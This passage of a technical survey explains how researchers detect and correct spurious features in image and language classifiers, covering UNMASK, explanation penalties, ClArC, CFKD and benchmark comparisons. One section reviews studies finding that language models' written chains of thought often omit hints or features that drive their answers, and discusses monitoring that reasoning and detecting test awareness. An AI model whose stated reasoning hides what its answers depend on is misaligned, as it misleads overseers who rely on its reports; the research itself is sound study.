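| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV tended to reject the spurious model. TCAV has to be given the concept in advance, so it could not have found an unsuspected signal. Without a warning, the median rating of the spurious model still fell from 4 to 3 with each type of explanation, so people became less sure about the model without rejecting it.

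*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It compares explanations of models that rely on a spurious signal with explanations of models that don't. A difference would show that the explanations contain useful information, but a developer usually has no clean version of the model to compare with.

Heatmaps have led researchers to features they hadn't suspected, such as the tag on the horse pictures and, with the help of SpRAy, the padded borders of the aeroplane pictures. In both cases, the researchers examined pictures that contained the feature. These successes don't show how often the same methods miss such features.

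### Proposing features and then editing them out

Features are easier to detect in text than in pictures, because a short program can check whether a sentence contains a given pattern. *UNMASK*, published by Ravuru and Srivastava in August 2026, uses this to search for spurious features automatically. They tested it on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training both on MNLI.

A large language model first reads batches of sentence pairs without their labels and proposes patterns that might be spurious. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains a negation. The researchers began with 625 candidates and had 172 left after removing duplicates and faulty code. They kept patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part, then chose the ten that scored highest.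 These included several versions of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis much longer than its premise.

So far, the method has only found correlations in the data. The researchers next took pairs where a pattern suggests the wrong label and checked whether the model predicted that label more often than when the pattern was absent. Both models did so for all ten patterns. But sentences with a pattern may differ from those without it in other ways, so the researchers also tested each pattern by editing it out.

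To test whether a model relies on a pattern, a language model rewrites sentence pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the relation is unchanged. The researchers then measure how much the edit lowers the probability that the tested model gives to the label associated with the pattern. They count the model as relying on the pattern if the average drop is statistically significant and larger than three percentage points.

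| Pattern | Associated label | Average change in probability | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | −6.7 points | Yes | No |
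| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 points | No | No |

Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. With only the earlier check and no edits, all ten would have passed for both models.

The last pattern in the table had the strongest association with its label of all ten. The odds of "contradiction" were about ten times as high when it was present. A strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this pattern's failure in the test as evidence of that. But the pattern is a doubtful example, because its average effect was about as large as that of negation, which passed. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few sentences to detect the effect reliably.

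The edits are also imperfect. Of 100 accepted edits that the researchers checked, 94 kept the correct label. Removing a pattern can also change a sentence's length or wording, and when a sentence contained several patterns, the researchers usually removed them together. They therefore describe each measured effect as an upper limit on what the pattern contributes alone. The method can find only patterns that a short program can express, so it misses features such as a writer's style.

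Two further experiments show why a person still has to interpret the results. On film reviews, the search found words strongly associated with the label, such as "terrible" and "excellent". Editing them out changed the model's predictions by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested passed. The model may still use opinion words, because the edits had to preserve the meaning of the review, so another word could express the same opinion.

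On a collection of toxic online comments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points, the largest effect of any pattern. UNMASK lists these words as a spurious feature, but many people would say that insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. The edit shows that the model depends on the words, but the designers have to decide whether it should.

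### Changing the inside of a model

Researchers can also change a feature inside the network. In an experiment described by Šekrst and Geld, Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to represent Texas and appeared before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

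Replacing the Texas pattern gives stronger evidence than observing it, because the replacement would have made no difference if the pattern had merely accompanied the answer without affecting it. Editing the question could not have shown that the model relied on the pattern. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" would also produce "Sacramento" in a model that had memorised the state capital for each city and never represented the state.

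The researchers found the pattern using a second model, which they had trained to imitate the first in a form that is easier to read, so a critic can object that the pattern belongs only to the imitation. But the researchers made the change in the original model and read the answer from it, and predictions based on an inaccurate imitation would tend to fail that test. Šekrst and Geld accept this argument in part, and regard the Dallas experiment as the best standard available. The experiment takes too much human work per question to be practical as a routine check.

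Even a successful intervention may not show what a pattern represents. Šekrst and Geld discuss another study, in which researchers looked for signs that a model believed someone was testing it. The internal measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers made prompts more or less realistic. It would also have done so if the model were responding to artificial wording or to the layout of a typical test. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the layout and the realism independently.

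Internal edits can also remove too much. In one experiment, UNMASK erased the directions in BERT's internal activity that corresponded to the spurious patterns. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 percentage points, so those directions must also have carried information the model needed for the task.

### Can one believe a model's written reasoning?

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the steps showed what the answer depended on, a reader could find a spurious feature without editing anything.

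In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations reveal the features it relies on. They gave models worked multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). On new questions, the models then chose (A) more often, including when it was wrong. They justified that answer using the content of the question and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. The order of the options had nothing to do with the content, so the change in answers shows that the models relied on a feature their explanations left out.

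In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put six kinds of hint into the prompts and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. For many of the hints, the models did so in fewer than 20% of cases. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 20% figure may not hold for current ones. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) reviews this and related work.

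Another approach is to edit a model's chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this by inserting mistakes or rewording the text. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in a crucial step, it probably didn't depend on that step. Models differed widely in how much they relied on their written reasoning, and larger models seemed to rely on it less. Lindsey and colleagues found cases in which the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku did not match its stated reasoning, and the model had put together plausible steps towards an answer that someone had suggested.

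Korbak and colleagues argue that reading a model's written reasoning is still a useful addition to other safety methods, although it will miss some misbehaviour. Their case is strongest for difficult problems, where a model may need the written steps to reach the answer at all. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that answers depended more on the reasoning when problems required more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. Tutek and colleagues removed the information in single steps from a model's parameters and found that only some steps mattered to the answer. A hint that gives away the answer makes the remaining steps unnecessary, so tests with hints may show written reasoning at its least reliable.

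However, spurious features are often of this kind, because they let a model answer without working through the problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that reading a model's reasoning can reveal undesirable behaviour but can't rule it out. If a model writes that it chose an answer because of a hint, a researcher can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes, but the researcher has to run the same test even when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint.

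## How can training penalise a model for using the wrong features?

A developer who knows that a classifier relies on a copyright tag can delete the tagged pictures and train again. As Anders and colleagues point out, this also discards everything else the model could have learned from those pictures. Another remedy is to change the loss. Ross and colleagues added an explanation penalty to it, a term that grows when the output is sensitive to inputs that someone has marked as irrelevant.

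### The loss, term by term

The marks form an annotation mask, a table A with a row for each training example and a column for each input element, such as a pixel. A_nd is 1 if element d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. Let p_nk be the probability that the model gives to class k on example n, and let y_nk be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

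cross-entropy = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk · log p_nk

explanation penalty = λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

weight decay = λ₂ · Σ_i θ_i²

The cross-entropy is the ordinary loss, summed over the examples. The explanation penalty starts with the gradient of the summed log probabilities of all the classes with respect to the input. Multiplying this gradient by the mask leaves only the marked elements, and squaring makes positive and negative gradients count equally. Weight decay, a common addition, sums the squares of all the model's parameters θ_i, and so favours small weights regardless of which features they are used for. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set the strength of the last two terms.

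If the mask contains only zeros, the penalty disappears. If it contains only ones, the penalty discourages sensitivity to every input. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that this alone can improve performance on new data. Developers can also annotate only some examples and fill the mask with zeros for the rest.

The mask has a separate row for each example, so it can mark a tag that appears in different corners of different pictures, or mark a feature as irrelevant in one picture but not in another. Ross and colleagues penalise the marked elements instead of deleting them because people make annotation mistakes. A wrongly marked pixel can still contribute to the prediction if using it lowers the cross-entropy enough to outweigh the penalty.

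### A worked example

Suppose a logistic regression has an intended feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, and both equal 1 in an example of the positive class. The weights (1, 2) give a score of 1 + 2 = 3, and the weights (3, 0) also give 3. Both sets of weights give the correct class a probability of p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3)) = 0.953, so the cross-entropy is the same.

The other class has probability 1 − p. The sum log p + log(1 − p) changes with x₂ at the rate

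(1 − 2p) · w₂,

which is −0.905 · 2 = −1.81 for the weights (1, 2). Its square is 3.28. For the weights (3, 0) the rate is zero.

| | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 3 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Penalty on the spurious feature, before multiplying by λ₁ | 3.28 | 0 |
| Weight decay, before multiplying by λ₂ | 5 | 9 |

Without the explanation penalty, training would favour (1, 2), since using both weights makes the sum of squares smaller. The penalty reverses this once 3.28λ₁ exceeds 4λ₂, that is, when λ₁ is more than about 1.2 times λ₂. In most of their experiments, Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 and λ₂ to 0.0001, so weight decay would hardly matter here.

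They report that penalising log probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over the classes was slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone. The example suggests a possible reason. The log probability of the predicted class changes with x₂ at the rate (1 − p)w₂, which is only 0.09 for the weights (1, 2) and shrinks further as the model becomes more confident. A model could therefore lower the penalty by raising its score, without relying any less on x₂. With two classes, the sum changes at the rate (1 − 2p)w₂, so the penalty on a confident model approaches w₂². However, this rate is zero when p = 0.5, so an example on which the model is undecided adds nothing to the penalty.

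### Why shrink the wrong gradients instead of enlarging the right ones?

Training could also require large gradients on the intended features. Ross and colleagues decided against this because a model that uses the right feature often has a small gradient there. With the weights (3, 0), the probability p of the positive class changes with x₁ at the rate 3p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when x₁ = 0, 0.14 when x₁ = 1 and 0.007 when x₁ = 2. The gradient is small on clear examples because the model is already nearly certain, so requiring a large one would penalise the model for being confident. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be either, whereas the gradient on an irrelevant feature should be zero everywhere.

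The drawback is that the penalty discourages one feature without determining which one the model uses instead. If the horse pictures also contain fences and the mask covers only the tags, the model may switch to the fences.

A feature can also have a large effect where its gradient is small. Suppose x₂ is 1 when a picture has a tag and 0 when it doesn't, and a network adds 3 / (1 + e^(−20(x₂ − 0.5))) to the score. This function is almost flat near 0 and 1 but rises steeply in between. Adding a tag raises the score by 3, yet the gradient at x₂ = 1 is only 0.003. If the total score is again 3, the penalty before its multiplier is about 0.000006. This can't happen in logistic regression, where the score has the same slope everywhere. Anders and colleagues make a similar objection to all such penalties. They cite work in which researchers changed a model's attributions almost at will without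 changing its predictions, and conclude that penalising attributions isn't guaranteed in general to correct the model.

The penalty also depends on the units of the inputs. If x₂ were 10 and its weight 0.2, x₂ would still contribute 2 to the score, but the penalty would be a hundred times smaller. So a developer has to put the inputs on comparable scales before applying the penalty.

### The original tests

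Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers. Their Toy Color dataset contains 5×5-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corners are the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A network can therefore classify every image by the corners alone or by the top row alone. Without the penalty, the networks learned the corner rule every time, whatever their random starting values.

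When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top row. They had to annotate about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training step included some of them. With intermediate numbers of annotations or intermediate values of λ₁, the networks often used a mixture of both rules. Both rules always hold here, so neither is spurious. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can steer a network from one rule to another, but not that it improves accuracy.

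A mask can also reduce the number of examples needed. The network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images when everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, but needed almost 10,000 without a mask. Marking only the corners as irrelevant had the opposite effect when there were few images, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn. There are 24 ways for three pixels to have different colours, but only 4 ways for the four corners to match.

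The Iris-Cancer dataset joins two unrelated tables, one of four measurements of iris flowers and one of 30 measurements of breast tumours. Each of its 100 rows describes a flower and a tumour, with each of the two iris species always paired with the same tumour class. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, the network averaged 92% accuracy on the test rows, but 81% when the flower measurements were removed from those rows. When training penalised the network for using the flower measurements, its accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them.

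On Decoy MNIST, where each digit image has a grey patch in one corner, the network trained without the penalty had 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. With the penalty, and with the mask marking the patch in each image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on ordinary digits.

These experiments tested the method under favourable conditions. The researchers had added the spurious features themselves, so they could mark every one exactly, and each feature occupied its own pixels or columns. A developer with Iris-Cancer could get the same result more easily by deleting four columns. Still, the experiments show that changing the loss can change which features a network relies on, because the network's accuracy on altered test data improved as well as its gradients.

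### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers usually choose settings such as λ₁ by accuracy on validation data, but this fails if those data contain the same spurious feature. For example, the grey patches made the training digits easier to classify, so accuracy on similar validation data would favour a λ₁ of zero.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about equally large. In their test, this setting also gave the highest accuracy on the altered data, and a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference. If λ₁ was far too large, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than guessing. For the weights (1, 2) in the worked example, the two terms are equal when λ₁ is about 0.015. The total loss, ignoring weight decay, is then 0.098 for (1, 2) and 0.049 for (3, 0).

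This rule needs no clean data, but it only balances two quantities and can't show whether the correction has worked. To check that, a developer still needs examples in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label.

### Finding another explanation without a mask

When nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues suggest a method they call find-another-explanation. They train a series of models, each of which has to avoid the inputs that earlier ones relied on, and ask an expert to choose among them.

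The first model trains without a mask. The researchers then compute its input gradients on every training example and mark each element whose gradient is at least some fraction, often 0.67, of the largest one. The second model trains with this mask. The researchers add the elements with its largest gradients to the mask for the third model, and so on. If accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing, there are probably no different rules left to learn. In the worked example, the weights (1, 2) would mask only x₂, because the gradient for x₁ is half as large.

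On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as expected, because the dataset has only two rules. On Iris-Cancer, later models relied less on the flower measurements and did better when these were missing. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, but by the last round some models had begun to use the patches again. On messages from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity, the most influential words changed from model to model. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

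The method produces alternatives but doesn't identify which is right, so the expert has to recognise the intended feature in the gradients. This may be easy when the feature is a grey patch, but hard when it consists of a thousand pixels with small gradients.

It can also miss alternatives. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), gives the example of two features that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature is enough, but the first network uses both equally. The mask then covers both, and the next network has no unmarked feature to turn to. The thesis solves this by training the two networks together and penalising the similarity of their gradients g and h,

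(g · h)² / (|g|² · |h|²).

This is 1 when the gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, it produced one network for each feature.

### Penalising contributions instead of gradients

A pixel mask can't separate a spurious feature from the intended one when both occupy the same pixels. In a colour version of the handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour in the training set, and the colours are inverted in the test set. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so masking those pixels would penalise the model for using either.

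Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the input gradient with contextual decomposition. This method divides a network's output into β, the part it attributes to a chosen group of inputs, and γ, the rest. It carries the two parts forward separately through each layer, and together they always add up to the ordinary output. In the worked example with the weights (1, 2), the spurious feature has β = 2, leaving γ = 1 for the intended one. Their loss is

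cross-entropy + λ · Σ |β(group) − target|,

where the sum runs over the examples and the chosen groups, after a conversion of the scores to probabilities. The target is zero for a group that should not matter.

Because β can describe a group of pixels, the developer can treat a shape differently from the pixels that form it. For the coloured digits, the researchers penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry only colour, and left combinations of pixels free. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, where guessing would have given 10%, so the network relied less on colour than before but still relied on it heavily. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. When the spurious feature was a separate grey patch, both penalties worked, and test accuracy was 97.2% with contextual decomposition and 99.0% with the gradient penalty.

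Contextual decomposition also needs less memory than a penalty on gradients. Minimising a gradient penalty requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which Rieger and colleagues say more than doubles the memory needed for training. Contextual decomposition needs only slightly more memory than ordinary training, and it is also faster when developers keep the early layers of an existing network fixed and train only the last few. The researchers also reduced the work of annotation. To find coloured patches in photographs of skin, they used a program that divided each picture into regions and marked those whose colour differed strongly from skin.

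A target other than zero can make a model rely more on a feature. In data on whether defendants would reoffend, Rieger and colleagues encouraged the network to use race and its interactions with other features. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the network wrongly classed as high-risk fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the network had only changed these figures to 44% and 23%. The network may have used race to correct for differences in what the other features meant, much as the model with two brain sensors used the second to subtract the heartbeat from the first. Penalising that model for using the second sensor, because it contained no signal, would have left the noise in the first. Before marking a feature as irrelevant, a developer therefore needs to consider whether the model could be using it to correct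 another.

### Influence functions and corrections by users

An input gradient measures how a trained model's output changes when its input changes and its weights stay fixed. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) instead bases its penalty on influence functions, which estimate how the result of training would have differed if a training example had been different. In the worked example, the input gradient measures how the score changes with x₂ while the weights stay at (1, 2), whereas an influence function estimates how the weights would have differed if x₂ had been different in one of the training examples.

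Shao and colleagues report that their penalty corrected classifiers in considerably less time than input gradients did and led to better explanations. But influence functions are harder to compute, because the usual formula uses the second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the parameters, and researchers have to approximate these for a large network.

The penalties described so far use a mask prepared before training. In explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting proposed, a person corrects the model while it trains. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach. As Anders and colleagues describe it, the person looks at explanations of individual predictions. When a prediction relies on a spurious feature, the person copies the example, replaces that feature in the copy with noise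 or another pattern, and adds the copy to the training data.

Adding the copies changes the training data instead of the loss, so it works even for models whose gradients are unavailable. In the horse example, the copies would include horses without a tag but no tags without a horse, so the classifier could still treat a tag as sufficient evidence of a horse. To prevent that, someone would have to add tags to pictures of other things.

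### Removing a direction inside the network

Anders and colleagues built such a step into class artifact compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that work on a network's internal activity. It only requires knowing which pictures have the spurious feature. Marking the pixels of every tag takes a lot of work, and a feature such as an overall tint may have no particular pixels to mark.

Let a be the list of activity values that a picture produces in one layer of the network. The developer compares pictures of the same class with and without the tag and looks for the direction v in which their activity differs. The pictures should be of the same class because otherwise v would also reflect the difference between horses and other things.

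One way to find v is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and use its weights. Delzer and Bender recommend a more robust estimate by Pahde and colleagues, which divides the covariance between the activity and the tag label by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this is the average activity with the tag minus the average without it. A classifier's weights can point in a different direction because they may also cancel noise.

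The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a step after the layer that gives every picture the same value along v. With v scaled to length 1 and z the average activity of the untagged pictures, the step replaces a with

a − v(v · a − v · z).

Suppose that a layer has two values, one for a horse's outline and one for the tag, and that z = (2, 0). If the estimated direction v is (0, 1), the correction changes a tagged horse from (2, 1) to (2, 0) and a tagged car from (0, 1) to (0, 0), which removes the tag and leaves the outline unchanged. But if v overlaps with the outline, as (0.6, 0.8) does, the tagged horse becomes (1.52, 0.36) and an untagged car changes from (0, 0) to (0.72, 0.96). The difference between their outline values shrinks from 2 to 0.8, so the correction also removes part of the intended feature.

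P-ClArC can work without retraining. In the logistic example, it would change the weights from (1, 2) to (1, 0), and the probability of the correct class would fall from 0.95 to 0.73. Training with an explanation penalty can compensate by raising the weight on the intended feature. Developers can also retrain the layers after the projection, but they have to keep the earlier layers fixed, because retraining those may move the tag to a different direction.

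The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the feature to pictures that lack it, so that it no longer distinguishes the classes. Adding a watermark to a picture is easier than removing one, because an opaque watermark hides what is underneath. But this version always requires further training, because a network that has learned to associate the watermark with horses would at first tend to classify all the newly watermarked pictures as horses.

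Dreyer and colleagues returned to the idea of a penalty in *From Hope to Safety* (2023). Their version, RR-ClArC, adds the term

λ · (∇_a [m · f(a)] · v)²,

where f(a) is the list of class scores and m gives a weight to each class. The gradient is with respect to the layer's activity, and multiplying by v leaves only the sensitivity to the tag's direction. Setting entries of m to zero turns the correction off for some classes. This is useful when water, for example, is spurious for boats but relevant to lakes. The other two versions treat all classes alike.

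In the researchers' comparison, the original gradient penalty taught models to focus on the object when the spurious feature had a specific location in the picture, but not when the feature was spread over the whole picture. RR-ClArC worked for both kinds of feature, but it can lower accuracy on clean pictures because the tag's direction may overlap with useful features here too.

All three versions depend on a good estimate of v. To compute it, the developer needs examples with and without the feature in at least one class, each labelled to show whether the feature is present. SpRAy's groups of heatmaps can sometimes supply these labels.

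### Generating counterexamples

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) requires no labels for the spurious feature. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop that starts with a trained classifier. For each training picture, a generator makes a small, realistic change that alters the classifier's answer. A teacher then compares the two pictures and decides whether the class has really changed. For a face labelled "smiling", the changed picture is a true counterfactual if the smile has disappeared, and a false one if the person is still smiling and only a copyright tag has faded. The false counterfactual joins the training data with its original label. The classifier then trains on the enlarged data, and the loop can begin again.

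The invented horse pictures show why this helps. If 475 horses have a tag and 25 don't, a classifier that uses only the tag will lead the generator to remove tags from horses without changing the horses, and to add tags to the 475 untagged pictures of other things. If every change succeeds, the data will contain 475 tagged and 500 untagged horses, and 500 tagged and 475 untagged pictures of other things. The tag will then be almost useless for predicting the class. Deep feature reweighting would instead have to reduce every group to 25 pictures, the size of the smallest.

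Descriptions of the method differ on whether to add the true counterfactuals to the training data. The original paper, *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), adds them with their new label. The 2025 paper does the same in its text, but its step-by-step algorithm adds only the false ones. Delzer and Bender also discard the true ones, because these usually fall into groups that are already large, so adding them would increase the imbalance.

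The generator is the hardest part to get right. A tiny change that looks like noise can reverse a network's answer without revealing which features it normally uses. Bender and colleagues therefore pass the changes through a diffusion model, which has learned what realistic pictures look like. They also compute the changes from a smoothed imitation of the classifier, limit each change to one feature if possible, and stop later counterfactuals for the same picture from repeating earlier changes. If a classifier relies on both a tag and a fence, separate counterfactuals can reveal each of them.

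The method can work even if every horse has a tag and nothing else does, because it creates horses without tags and other things with them. It can also reveal that a classifier relies on size, colour balance or the absence of something, which a heatmap may not show. It is less practical with many classes, since each counterfactual covers only a change from one class to another.

A human teacher needs to know the subject but not machine learning. Judging thousands of pairs is slow, so for large experiments the researchers replaced the person with a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. This makes the experiments easier to repeat, but a developer who had such data could train the original model on it directly. Another automatic teacher uses outlines of the relevant objects to check where the picture changed, but those outlines again require annotation.

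The teacher's answers also help choose a model when the validation data contain the spurious feature. Bender and colleagues make counterfactuals from validation pictures and measure feedback accuracy, the share that the teacher accepts as true. The tag classifier would score 95% on ordinary validation pictures but close to zero on feedback accuracy, because its counterfactuals would change the tags and not the animals. A low score could also mean that the generator makes poor pictures.

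## How well have explanation penalties worked on images and tabular data?

Most of the favourable results for these corrections come from the researchers who designed them. Delzer and Bender note that independent benchmarks often report mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matches or beats the best corrections. But those benchmarks left out some of the newest explanation-based methods.

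In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five methods. Three use explanations. CFKD adds generated counterexamples to the training data, RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to the spurious feature's direction inside the network, and P-ClArC removes that direction. The other two, last-layer retraining and group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), use only group labels. The study cites the 2017 gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues but does not test it. Delzer and Bender also worked on the 2025 CFKD paper, so their study is a more independent test of the other four methods.

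### Five datasets with very few counterexamples

| Dataset | Classes | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Person is smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Person is blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without breast cancer metastases | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
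| Follicles | Ovarian follicle is primordial or growing | Size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of the pictures and contradicts it in 2%. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the spurious feature, and the other is split 98 to 2. Each version has 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has 8 pictures for training and 2 for validation. The symmetric version has two such groups, and the asymmetric version has one.

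The Follicles dataset was too small to resample in this way, so the researchers used all 1,507 images. About 83% of the primordial follicles are small and 80% of the growing ones are large. This correlation between size and class is weaker than the correlations in the other datasets, but it occurs naturally.

For each version, the researchers trained one network (a ResNet-18) from scratch, then applied every correction to it. Before correction, the symmetric Squares network scored 100% on the training pictures and 97.5% on the validation pictures. On the test pictures, where all four groups were equally large, it scored 51.1%, close to the 50% that a network would score if it used only the background.

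### How Group DRO works

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with 1% of the pictures has little influence on it. Group DRO instead minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst,

max over g of L_g,

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Suppose a network follows the watermark and has a loss of 0.05 on each of the two large groups and 3 on each of the two small ones. In a symmetric dataset, its average loss is 0.98 · 0.05 + 0.02 · 3, or about 0.11, which looks good. Group DRO would count the loss as 3.

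Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues gave every group a weight that grows when the group's loss has been high, and minimised the weighted sum of the losses. They also added C / √n_g to the loss of a group with n_g training examples, where C is a setting the developer chooses. This term gives extra priority to small groups, because models tend to do worse on new data from them. For groups of 392 and 8 pictures, as in the symmetric datasets, the term is seven times as large for the smaller group.

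Group DRO can do little once a network has memorised its counterexamples, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues used strong weight decay and early stopping to address this. Delzer and Bender also used strong weight decay, but they applied Group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training, so that all five methods would start from the same point. Most of these networks already classified every training picture correctly, which probably put Group DRO at a disadvantage.

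### Results with correct group labels

The table gives the average of the four group accuracies on the test pictures, in percent. All methods except CFKD had correct labels for the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
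| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

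CFKD did best on six of the nine and second best on two. The average gain over all nine was 19 percentage points for CFKD, 14 for RR-ClArC, 11 for P-ClArC, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for last-layer retraining. Only CFKD made much difference on CelebA Blond, where the spurious feature, gender, is a combination of many visible details.

The ranking is less clear for worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
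|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
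| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

On this measure, CFKD averages 63% and RR-ClArC 61%, while Group DRO and P-ClArC tie at 48%. So the methods using explanations did not all beat the methods without them on both measures. Even the best corrections often left one group with many errors. After CFKD, the symmetric Smiling network still misclassified almost half of its worst group.

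CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the average score did not change and the worst group's score fell six points. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue pictures and could not find the cause. They point out that judging such pictures takes expert knowledge of tissue, so a developer might be unable to repair the method in the fields where it is most needed.

Last-layer retraining did much worse than in the original experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, but under much worse conditions. The method needs groups of equal size, so with eight counterexamples per group it had 32 pictures in total. These came from the training set, and the networks usually classified all of them correctly already, which left almost no loss to reduce. On Follicles, by contrast, it had 93 pictures per group, the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, and average group accuracy rose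 by ten points.

In Delzer and Bender's experiments on symmetric Squares, CFKD retrained only the last layer and reached 94.5%, compared with 52.1% for the method called last-layer retraining. The earlier layers must therefore have contained the necessary information, which counts against the researchers' suggestion that changing the last layer alone may not be enough on Squares. The gap came from the pictures used for retraining and how they chose the final model.

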